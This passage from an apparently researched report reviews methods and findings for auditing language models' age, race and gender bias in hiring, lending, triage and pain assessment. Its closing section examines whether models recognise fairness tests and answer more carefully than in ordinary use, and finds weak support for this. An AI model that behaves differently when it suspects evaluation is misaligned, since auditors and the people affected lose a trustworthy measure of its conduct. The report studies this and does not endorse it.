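| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 10 |

All ten post-trained models significantly favoured younger applicants, and the gap had widened in eight of them. The change in racial gaps was much less consistent and depended almost entirely on two models.

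Some of the widening probably reflects the models learning to do the task. Granite's base model barely responded to skills, so its lack of an age gap is not evidence of fairness. Post-training widened the age gap by an average of about 2 points in the five models whose base versions responded most to skills, and by about 5 points in the other five. The 2-point figure is the better guide to any effect of post-training specific to age, but it is an average of three increases and two decreases.

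Olmo's developer has published versions of the model from each stage of post-training. The age gap rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in the later stages. The weight that Olmo gave to qualifications also increased most during supervised fine-tuning. Results from one model can't show whether the two changes usually occur together.

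Human employers are particularly reluctant to call back older women, but this pattern did not appear in the models. Among White applicants, the extra penalty for being both older and female, beyond the separate effects of age and sex, was at most about 2 points and was significant in only two of the ten post-trained models.

Bone and colleagues also had the models rate each applicant alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Post-training again shifted the ratings against older applicants, but by only 0.075 points. A slight preference can determine which of two similar applicants a model chooses while barely affecting their individual ratings.

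### What the graduation date leaves to inference

Changing only the graduation year seems to avoid the choice between giving both applicants equal experience and giving each the experience typical of their age. Each profile listed only a name, a job title, a degree, a college with a graduation year, and a few skills. Because the profiles included no work history, the older applicant's showed no missing years, and neither applicant had more experience on paper.

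But the graduation date affects how the rest of the profile reads. One of the published examples is a senior project engineer who graduated in 1999. The same title would suggest a rapid rise if the date were 2021 and a career that had levelled off if it were 1991. The researchers drew job titles by occupation without regard to age, so a few of the youngest applicants must have had implausibly senior jobs, and a model that favours them may be rewarding apparent talent rather than youth.

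The date could also help an older applicant, since someone who graduated in 1991 has probably done more work than the profile lists. The experiment measures the net effect of these inferences and of any response to age itself. It is good evidence of how the models treat older graduation dates in short profiles, but weaker evidence that they treat older people worse than equally qualified younger ones, especially in professional jobs, where experience matters more than in cleaning or retail.

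A tester could separate the possible causes by varying graduation year and work history independently. Some older applicants would have ten years of relevant work and an ordinary explanation for their other working years, some would have a full career, and some would have recently retrained. If all of them lost to younger applicants by about the same margin, neither missing years nor outdated training would be a likely cause. If the gap disappeared for those with a full career, the models were probably penalising a lack of experience. The tester would also need to keep the seniority of job titles plausible at each age.

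The names are another weakness, though probably a small one. Bone and colleagues used the same lists of names for applicants of both ages. Lori and Todd were much more common among Americans born around 1970 than among those born around 2000, so some of the young applicants had names more typical of middle-aged people. This would tend to blur the contrast between the age groups and make the gap look smaller.

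### Rejected by nine models out of ten

Employers that use different models may still turn away the same people. Bone and colleagues counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called it back in fewer than half the trials. If each model had rejected half the profiles independently of the others, about 1 per cent would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6 per cent for the base models and 17.3 per cent for the post-trained ones.

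Most of this increase occurred because the post-trained models agreed more often about who was better qualified. Employers would want that agreement, but it leaves weaker applicants with fewer chances. Age also affected who was excluded. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older profiles and 14.5 per cent of younger ones, so an older profile was almost 40 per cent more likely to be excluded.

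These rates do not estimate how many people would fail to find work, because every model compared the applicant with the same rival. A decent applicant facing an excellent one could lose ten times, whereas real applicants face different competitors at each firm. The rates also depend heavily on the format of the test. When the models rated applicants one at a time, the exclusion rate for the post-trained versions ranged from 47 to 55 per cent across demographic groups, although older applicants still tended to have the higher rates. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so they may not represent the commercial systems over which older applicants have begun to bring legal claims.

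### Stated ages, opinions and names

Other researchers have reported that models favour older people, or that the disadvantage begins at a particular age. These results are hard to compare with the hiring experiment because each study used a different age cue and gave the models a different task.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, stated ages outright. They gave Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model long since replaced, 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, including loans, job offers and parole. Each person had one of nine ages from 20 to 100. The model's probability of answering "yes", the favourable outcome, was generally lower for older people. Rewording the prompts changed the size of this gap but not its direction. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details,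 greatly reduced its average bias across age, race and gender.

The paper's main analysis fitted a straight line to the nine ages, so the result is evidence of a steady decline with age, not of a drop at 60. The paper describes a disadvantage for people over 60, but 60 was only the age it compared all the others with.

Stating the age did not solve the matching problem either. In one prompt, a 30-year-old accountant has a few years of experience and would be a junior employee. If the tester changes only the age to 60, the model must judge a 60-year-old with a few years of experience and no account of the other decades. Some of the decisions also failed the condition that age be irrelevant, including those about organ transplants, adoption and military enlistment. A model has good reason, for example, to be less willing to enlist a 90-year-old than a 20-year-old.

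*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for opinions without giving them any applicants. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, had to agree or disagree with the statement that "organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and with its reverse. The researchers asked in twelve languages and scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The abstract reports that all ten models favoured older workers, but in the detailed results nine did, mostly by a small amount, and the tenth showed no significant preference.

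Most of the models disagreed, on average, both that younger workers are better and that older workers are better. They leaned towards older workers only in the sense that they rejected the claim about younger ones more firmly, so even "favoured" is misleading. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged −1.47 on the statement that younger workers are better. Guey and colleagues list its result for the reverse statement as 0.91 and interpret this as agreement that older workers are better. But their method changes the sign of the answers to the reverse statement before averaging, and the published totals add up only if the 0.91 is already in that form. GPT-5.2's average answer was therefore −0.91. Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that older workers are better.

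In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) used first names to signal age. They gave five small models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two names fitted better, one popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s. Four of the five tended to choose the older name, while a version of Llama very slightly favoured the newer one. The order in which the names were listed had a much larger effect than age. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name listed were between about 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second.

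By 2026, someone born in the 1980s was about 40, and someone born in the 2010s was still a child or a teenager. The sentences described people celebrating a 45th birthday, filling out a tax return or going to a 20th high school reunion, so a model had good reason to choose the older name for any of these. An overall preference for older names may only mean that more of the sentences were about adults. Also, 40-year-olds are not the group most affected by age discrimination in hiring.

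A model may reject a generalisation about younger workers and still choose the younger of two applicants. GLM-4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, leaned slightly towards older workers in the test of opinions, while GLM 4, from the same company, had the largest gap against older applicants in the hiring experiment. Because these are different models, the results are only weak evidence of inconsistency, and giving both tasks to the same model would be a fairer test. A difference between its opinions and its choices would not be surprising, since models have shown a similar difference between their responses to stated race and to dialect.

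## Separating bias from chance and sensitivity to wording

As the hiring experiments showed, a flip rate is a poor guide to whether a model favours one group. If a tester swaps the names in 100 pairs of applications and 15 decisions change, eight changes might favour the White name and seven the Black name, a gap of one percentage point that chance could easily produce. If all 15 favoured the White name, the gap would be 15 points, and 15 changes would all favour the same group by chance only about once in 16,000 tests. McNemar's test can distinguish the two cases.

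The tester also needs to know what caused the changes. Some might have happened if the tester had run the same applications twice with the same names, and others might have followed any small edit to the text. A careful test therefore measures how much the output changes when the tester reruns the same input (the noise floor), rewords it without changing its meaning (the paraphrase baseline), and changes the identity cue. The tester can then compare the third result with the first two.

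### Running the same input again

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of AI systems that handle a patient in several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran each of sixteen fictional cases ten times with nothing changed, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. They then compared every pair of runs of the same case, which gave 45 pairs per case. For their main model, a small version of Claude, the two runs in a pair disagreed on 8.7 per cent of decisions.

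The rate was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution over controlled drugs. If changing the ethnicity flipped 10 per cent of answers, that would be well above the noise for intensive care and well below it for controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of the noise in that decision may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and most of the disagreement came from a few close calls.

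Testers can't use one model's noise floor for another. Across six models it ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and the lowest and highest figures both came from models with about four billion parameters. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the noise. It did so for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an online provider still gave inconsistent answers 2.3 per cent of the time. Providers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change a close decision.

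Hardware can also affect a model's decisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that faster, less precise arithmetic changed some of a language model's decisions on two kinds of graphics processor, but only 38 per cent of the affected decisions changed on both.

Averages vary less between runs than individual decisions do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its baseline questions, the average result moved by 1.1 points in one set of questions and 1.7 in another. The largest movement, 5.24 points, was in a condition about age. A tester comparing two age groups could therefore find a five-point gap even if the system treated both groups the same.

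It seems natural to look for bias by checking whether the flip rate exceeds the noise floor, but this is a weak test. Suppose a model accepts an applicant with probability p_A under name A and p_B under name B. If the tester runs each version once, the chance that the decisions differ is

flip rate = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A) = average noise floor + (p_A − p_B)²

The noise floor for name A is 2p_A(1 − p_A), where p_A is the acceptance rate for that name, and the same formula applies to name B. If the acceptance rates are 60 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, the noise floors are 48 and 50 per cent, which average 49 per cent. The flip rate between the two names is 50 per cent, so B's ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate just one percentage point above the average noise floor.

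If the tester reruns only one version, bias can push the flip rate below the noise floor. If a model accepts an applicant 60 per cent of the time under name A and 80 per cent under name B, two runs under A will differ 48 per cent of the time, which is the noise floor, but a run under A will differ from a run under B only 44 per cent of the time, which is the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate within the noise floor is not evidence of fairness. They advise testers to rerun both versions, report each kind of decision separately, and test the direction of the changes.

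In the researchers' own pilot, describing a patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning the original description changed 5. Without the rerun, the 6 changes might have been mistaken for evidence of bias. The researchers then discovered that they had reissued one of the original prompts with extra wording, so some of the changes were due to that wording rather than identity or chance.

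### Rewording the input

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues also tested whether edits unrelated to gender would change a model's answers. They used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9 per cent of one model's answers, and rewording a sentence changed 14.1 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. A larger model changed fewer answers, 7.4 per cent after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after rewording. That difference was small but statistically significant.

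The full test has five steps:

1. Change the identity cue in each prompt and calculate what share of the tokens changed.
2. Have another language model reword the original prompt, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Give all three versions to the model under test and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
4. For each prompt, measure how far the probabilities moved after the identity change, and subtract how far they moved after the rewording.
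5. Test whether the average of these differences is further above zero than chance would explain.

The demographic swap and the paraphrase it is compared with need to alter about the same number of tokens, because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5 per cent of the tokens in patients' descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6 per cent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, rising to 14 per cent when they reworded 60 per cent of the tokens. If a tester compared a one-word change of ethnicity with a paraphrase of the whole prompt, a real bias could look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. In one 58-token question about arm pain, the gender swap altered a single token, so the matched paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

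The test uses probabilities because a flip rate misses any shift that leaves the likelier answer unchanged. One measure of such shifts is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. When the probability of "yes" falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the divergence is about 0.021. A fall from 55 to 45 per cent gives about 0.007, yet only that fall changes the likelier answer and counts as a flip.

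In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that divergence measures reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates usually missed. Divergence measures use the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. A tester can estimate them by running each prompt many times, but this costs more.

The researchers then reanalysed an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that models' triage decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They used four edits on 100 patient descriptions: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding emotional language. Assessing each edit with two Llama models, three decisions and five measures gave 120 tests. Five were significant, all for emotional language in the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

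Rerunning the prompts alone would not have produced this result. In a separate analysis, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but it changed them more than paraphrasing did in only 2 of those 14. The paraphrase test is also stricter in other ways, so wording does not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

### When the changes favour one group

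A system that reacts to any edit can still harm one group. Suppose that rewording 1,000 applications changes 140 decisions, half in each direction. Making the applicants older also changes 140 decisions, but 100 of those changes go against the applicant and 40 go in the applicant's favour. The rate of favourable decisions is then 6 percentage points lower for the older applicants, but the five-step test could miss this because it measures how much the answers change and ignores the direction.

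Yang and colleagues reply that a suspicion about direction needs a test of direction. They demonstrated one on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking the model which profession each person had. For each biography they calculated the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse", and fitted

change in log-odds = β × d + error

with d = 1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. They estimated β at about −0.5, far from zero by any statistical standard. For a biography on which the model was undecided, making the person female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50 per cent to about 38. But the model was usually so confident that the answer stayed the same, and the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The flip rate would have made a clear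 bias look negligible.

None of the 120 triage tests measured whether the changes favoured men or women. The result is good evidence that the models were not unusually sensitive to gender, but they could still have had a small, consistent preference for one gender.

The same limitation affects their evidence on age and race. They gave the Llama models the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues' study. In the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, which would turn an even chance into 73 per cent. Making the person 100 years old instead of 60 lowered the log-odds by 0.72, which would turn an even chance into about 33 per cent. Yet none of the 14 changes of age, race or gender moved the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did.

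These results are compatible. A higher age moves answers mostly downwards, while rewording might move them just as far but in both directions. The reanalysis by Yang and colleagues did not test direction and used different models, so it does not overturn the original finding of a disadvantage for older people.

### Nonsense words and a patient called Greg Baker

A consistent shift in one direction is stronger evidence of bias than a high flip rate, but wording can still cause it. Unlike paraphrasing, which changes different words in each prompt, a name swap may make the same substitution every time. If a model reacts to something about that name other than the age or ethnicity it suggests, the effect will look as consistent as bias.

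One control is to replace names with nonsense. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a model that ranks documents by how well they match a search, such as a search for an experienced doctor. Swapping names in a professional profile changed the profile's score by an average of 11.4 per cent. Swaps involving invented strings of letters changed it by 13.7 per cent, and changes to numbers by only 1.5 per cent. The model evidently responds strongly to unfamiliar strings, so a large effect from swapping names is not enough to show that ethnicity caused it.

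But nonsense words are an imperfect control, because replacing a name with one may remove the sign that the profile describes a person. Kong used only five pairs for each kind of edit and did not fully match them. A large reaction to nonsense words also doesn't rule out a consistent preference for White names over Black ones.

Using several real names per group is often more informative, as Richard Young and Alice Matthews found in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They compared patients of other identities with White men, using two names for each identity. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but nearly all of that difference came from one of the two White men's names. On a ten-point scale, the other patients averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker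 had been the only White man, the researchers might have reported a preference for every other group. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. Testers usually check for this with the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference, and commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a fair system undergoes 20 independent tests at that threshold, the chance that at least one will show a significant difference is 64 per cent.

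The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues used it on groups of 12 tests, so each result needed a p-value below about 0.004. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but with hundreds of tests it can hide real effects. A false discovery correction is more lenient: it aims to keep false alarms to, say, 5 per cent of the reported findings on average. The tester sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank k at which

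p(k) ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

and counts the k smallest as findings.

Young and Matthews used this method in the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, meaning particular settings such as step-by-step reasoning on or off. Each model assessed patients in pain under eight identities, which combined four races with two sexes. The prompts indicated race with either a label or a name. A clinician had written 50 of the cases for an earlier test called Q-Pain, and the researchers had drafted another six with the help of a language model. They compared the other seven identities with a White man on each outcome, making 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after the correction.

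Nearly half of the comparisons, 672 of them, could not have produced a finding because they used only six cases each. With six cases, the statistical test has only 64 possible patterns of results, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. Including these comparisons made the threshold stricter for the other 714, but leaving them out would not have changed the outcome. The strongest result came from Beam, a new open model, which rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's, with a p-value of about 0.0007. Among 714 comparisons, that would count as a finding only if about ten had p-values that small.

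Young and Matthews also corrected for the seven identities within each configuration and outcome, using a slightly less strict variant of the Bonferroni method. Six differences remained significant, all with race stated outright and all in favour of Black patients. This correction is more relevant to a hospital considering Beam, which has good reason to look at Beam's own results, while someone asking whether language models in general treat patients differently should allow for all 1,386 comparisons. Neither analysis showed a significant disadvantage for Black patients.

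### No difference found, or a difference shown to be small

A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, whether shrinking a model changes its answers: with few enough test questions, nothing is detectable. Researchers can report how large a difference would have to be for their study to have a good chance of finding it. For paired results the usual formula is

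smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between pairs and n is the number of independent cases. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of passing it.

One of the configurations in the pain study was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on. When the prompt stated the patient's race, the smallest detectable difference in how often this model offered an opioid was 8.7 percentage points. If it had offered opioids to Black patients 5 points less often, the study would probably have missed the difference. Halving the detectable difference would take about four times as many cases.

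An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is small. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, then runs one test to rule out a difference above that margin and another to rule out an equally large difference in the opposite direction. In practice, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie within the margin on both sides of zero.

The tester should set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, based on how large a difference would matter to the people affected. Otherwise the tester can widen the margin until the system passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data, but treats them only as bounds on how large an effect could be, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

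For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point on the 0-to-10 scale, half the change that is clinically meaningful for patients with chronic pain. They added this analysis to their smaller study after seeing its results, then used the same margin in the larger one. For opioid decisions, the margin was 10 percentage points. Four results from the two studies illustrate the possible outcomes. "Difference found" means that the result held after correction within the configuration.

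| Configuration and outcome | Patients compared with White men | Difference and 95% interval | Difference found? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, pain rating | Asian men | −0.10 points (−0.20 to 0.00) | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3, strong opioid recommended | Black women | −10 percentage points (−23 to +3) | No | No |
| DeepSeek, reasoning off, pain rating | Black men | +0.15 points (+0.07 to +0.23) | Yes | Yes |
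| DeepSeek, reasoning on, opioid offered | Black men | +10 percentage points (+4 to +18) | Yes | No |

Neither of Gemma's differences is statistically significant, but they support different conclusions. The gap in pain ratings is too small to matter by the researchers' standard. The opioid result is compatible with no gap, but also with Gemma recommending a strong opioid for Black women 23 percentage points less often. The intervals for both results are probably too narrow, because Gemma's 30 pairs came from only six cases. A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter, as with DeepSeek's pain ratings.

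Across both studies, every difference in pain ratings was within one point. That is a generous margin for an average difference between groups, but on the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point. The evidence that differences are small is weaker for opioids. On the same cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 10 percentage points, and only 170 were within 5. In the smaller study, which had six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

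The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did. For the White man whose race was stated, one copy of Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses, while a small Llama model did so in 93 per cent. Another copy of the same Gemma model, which ran on a provider's computers with more precise arithmetic and different software, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the first. A patient would have good reason to worry about these differences, although they aren't ethnic bias. Because copies of the same model can differ this much, a hospital can't rely on a test of a copy running elsewhere.

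### Checking that the test can detect a bias

Even a precise estimate of zero is little evidence that a model is unbiased if the test could not have detected a bias. A positive control checks for this by including a difference that the method should detect. Yang and colleagues swapped patients' gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer changed 87 per cent of the time in the smaller Llama model and 96 per cent in the larger one, and their test easily detected the effect. They also made patients one year older and asked the same question, to check that the test did not report an effect when nothing relevant had changed. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was only just significant.

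In hiring, a tester can check whether the model prefers better applicants. This check matters because a model that gives every résumé the same score would show no racial gap. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports an audit that ran it on three models before concluding that racial and gender bias in their résumé ratings was very small. But a model that passes the check may still have a racial bias too small for the audit to detect.

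In a better positive control, the tester plants a disparity about as large as the one they want to rule out, as researchers have done in tests of hiring, lending and triage. To rule out a gap of 3 percentage points, for example, a tester could take a copy of the results, change 3 in every 100 of one group's decisions from acceptance to rejection, and see whether the analysis finds the gap. This checks only the statistics. To check the prompts as well, the tester could instruct the model to favour one group slightly and rerun the whole experiment.

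In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 per cent of responses. The gaps between groups were almost exactly zero because the models were hardly assessing the pain. The researchers then replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patients' behaviour, such as pacing the room or lying still in the dark. For each of the six cases in the first study, the small Llama model still gave the same rating whoever the patient was.

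## How the question is asked, and whether the model recognises a test

Suppose a tester makes four copies of one job application, under the names Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. The tester can ask a model to score each copy separately, decide whether each applicant should get an interview, or rank all four. The same slight preference can look negligible in the scores and interview decisions but overwhelming in the ranking.

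### Rating, deciding and ranking

Suppose a model's underlying scores for applicants are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and a White name adds 0.1. If the model reports whole numbers, the bonus raises about one rating in ten by a full point and leaves the rest unchanged. The average gap is still 0.1 points, but a tester who tries only a few applications will probably miss it.

If the model approves every application above a cut-off, the bonus for White names matters only to applicants just below it. About one application in forty is that close, so the gap in approval rates is 2.5 percentage points. But if the model ranks copies of the same application, the one with the White name comes first every time. Ranking identical applications is therefore the most sensitive of the three formats, but it exaggerates how often the preference would matter, because real applicants are rarely identical.

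Each format also affects the results in its own way. Ratings can bunch at the top of the scale. Yes-or-no answers depend on how strict the model is. In a ranking, the model may rate two people equally, and if the prompt forbids ties, something arbitrary, such as who came first on the list, has to settle the order.

Earlier experiments suggest that comparing people directly magnifies small preferences. In Bone and colleagues' study, a preference for younger applicants affected choices between two people but barely changed their individual ratings. Rozado (2026) describes a similar result for gender, with models choosing women's résumés more often in direct comparisons but rating men and women nearly equally when assessing them one at a time.

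### Requests for charitable aid

Changing the format of the question might even reverse a model's preference. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand after studying nearly 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, and signalled race with 40 full names that people had rated as similar in competence and diligence. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each group.

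In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, a difference that chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes only from the results for Asian claimants, whose advantage in the ratings was only just significant.

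In the transparent groups, the appeals were identical except for the names. In the disguised groups, each claimant had a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that every race appeared with each one equally often. When the claimants in a transparent group differed by race, the median model always divided the money equally. It did so in only 2 per cent of disguised groups. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 in transparent groups to $121 in disguised ones, on an average share of $2,500.

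That comparison probably overstates the effect of disguise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out. If a model had no preference but its measured gap varied by chance with a standard deviation of $100, the average size would still be about $80. This inflates the results for disguised groups much more than those for equal splits, which have no gap to vary.

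Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected a test of bias, repeated a response learned from similar tests in their training, or given the right answer to identical appeals. The first two explanations gain some support from groups in which only the cause of the hardship varied. The models seldom split the money equally in those groups, and people whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves. But a charity might reasonably care about the cause of a hardship, so a fairer comparison would vary a detail that is as irrelevant to the decision as race but has nothing to do with discrimination.

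### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made that comparison and also checked whether the reversal occurs outside charity. They combined Lukk's 40 names with twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency patients from Morla and colleagues' published materials. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts were brief, and the ranking prompt allowed ties.

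Before collecting any data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would change direction between ratings and rankings. They found no sign that it did, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as the one Lukk had reported. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after a false discovery rate correction.

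A slight advantage for Black applicants in some ratings is still more plausible than no difference at all. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points, and would have been clearly significant if it had been the only test. In triage, the difference was close to zero.

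The first hiring rankings were much less precise. The estimated gap was 0.03 positions in favour of Black applicants, but the interval ran from 0.15 against them to 0.20 in their favour. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 groups of job applications to the original 150 and ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.067 positions, the size of the penalty Lukk found for Asian applicants. The enlarged sample ruled out a gap above 0.052 positions in either direction.

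They did not enlarge the samples for lending and triage. The smallest gaps those rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, two to three times the published penalty, so a penalty of the published size could go undetected in either field. Even in hiring, they ruled out such a penalty only for Black applicants compared with White applicants, and Lukk had already found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. It is still unknown whether these models penalise Asian applicants in rankings.

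The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings as a positive control. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 (roughly half a position) as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals for both included zero. The method can therefore detect a large bias, but this control doesn't show that it can detect one as small as Lukk's. The evidence against a ranking penalty in hiring comes from the larger sample.

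When the five models repeated Lukk's own task, Black claimants again came out ahead in ratings and Asian claimants behind in rankings, but neither result was statistically significant. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid appeals may cause the reversal, or that Lukk's ban on ties may contribute to it. The ban is unlikely to be the main cause, because by their recalculation Lukk's Asian penalty was larger in disguised groups (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050), and models hardly ever try to declare a tie when the appeals differ.

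### Order, layout and wording

Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the applicants so that each race appeared equally often in each place on the list, which let them measure the effect of order separately. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the same rankings. The data aren't enough to establish which effect is really larger, but order mattered at least about as much as anything the names conveyed.

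A tester who always listed the White applicant first would have measured a White advantage of about 0.11 positions in a model with no racial preference. Rotating the order of the applicants removes this error from a test, but order can still affect the ranking when an employer gives a model a list in only one order. Alphabetical order could create an ethnic gap, since Chen and Garcia come before Washington and Williams.

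The problem may be worse in long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on questions with up to 160 possible answers, placing the correct one evenly throughout the list. As the list grew, the models' choices shifted towards the beginning, especially in smaller models. Software that ranks a hundred résumés at once could have the same weakness, though the study did not test hiring decisions. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), where models decided which academics should receive scarce data or papers, order also affected some choices more in the small open models Gemma and Llama than in GPT, Gemini and Claude.

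The layout of the answers can also change a score. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about bias. It used 22 layouts, for example with lettered or bulleted options, and ran each layout five times. For a typical model and topic, the layout accounted for 55 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. Chance alone would produce about 19 per cent in a design of this size. One model's age-bias score ranged from 0 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a tester could have called it unbiased or mildly biased depending on the layout.

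Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect when they reworded their instructions for rating job applicants. When they compared ratings of the same applications, one new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points. That wording had at first seemed to have a large effect, with Black applicants scoring 0.42 points below White ones, but a flaw in the schedule had broken the basic rule of a paired prompt by putting Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names.

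### How researchers measure test recognition

A model that recognises a fairness test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. In the forced-choice version, the model chose from five purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the open version, it answered in its own words, and a program searched the answer for keywords.

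| What the model had judged | Called a fairness test, forced choice | Called a fairness test, own words | All applicants tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One application with four different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Four different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Four different applications, names from one racial group | 74% | 5% | 0% |
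| A single application | about 50% | 0% | Not applicable |

Forced choice greatly overstated recognition of the less obvious tests. Models labelled 74 per cent of the groups in the fourth row as fairness tests, although all the names in each group came from the same race and sex. Offering that answer evidently led models to choose it. The open question can understate recognition, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Both questions come after the ranking, so neither can establish that suspicion affected it.

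The models also tied every group of applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, where they had no racial preference to hide. This undermines the argument that ties in a transparent comparison, such as those in the first row, are themselves a sign that a model has spotted the test and hidden a racial preference. Equal ranks are the right answer for equal applications, and the prompt allowed them. But because the models nearly always recognised the groups with identical applications as tests, the experiment can't separate the effect of recognition from that of identical content.

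Recognising the test is also a poor explanation for the small gaps in the ratings. The models rated applications one at a time, and in their own words they never described an application shown alone as a fairness test.

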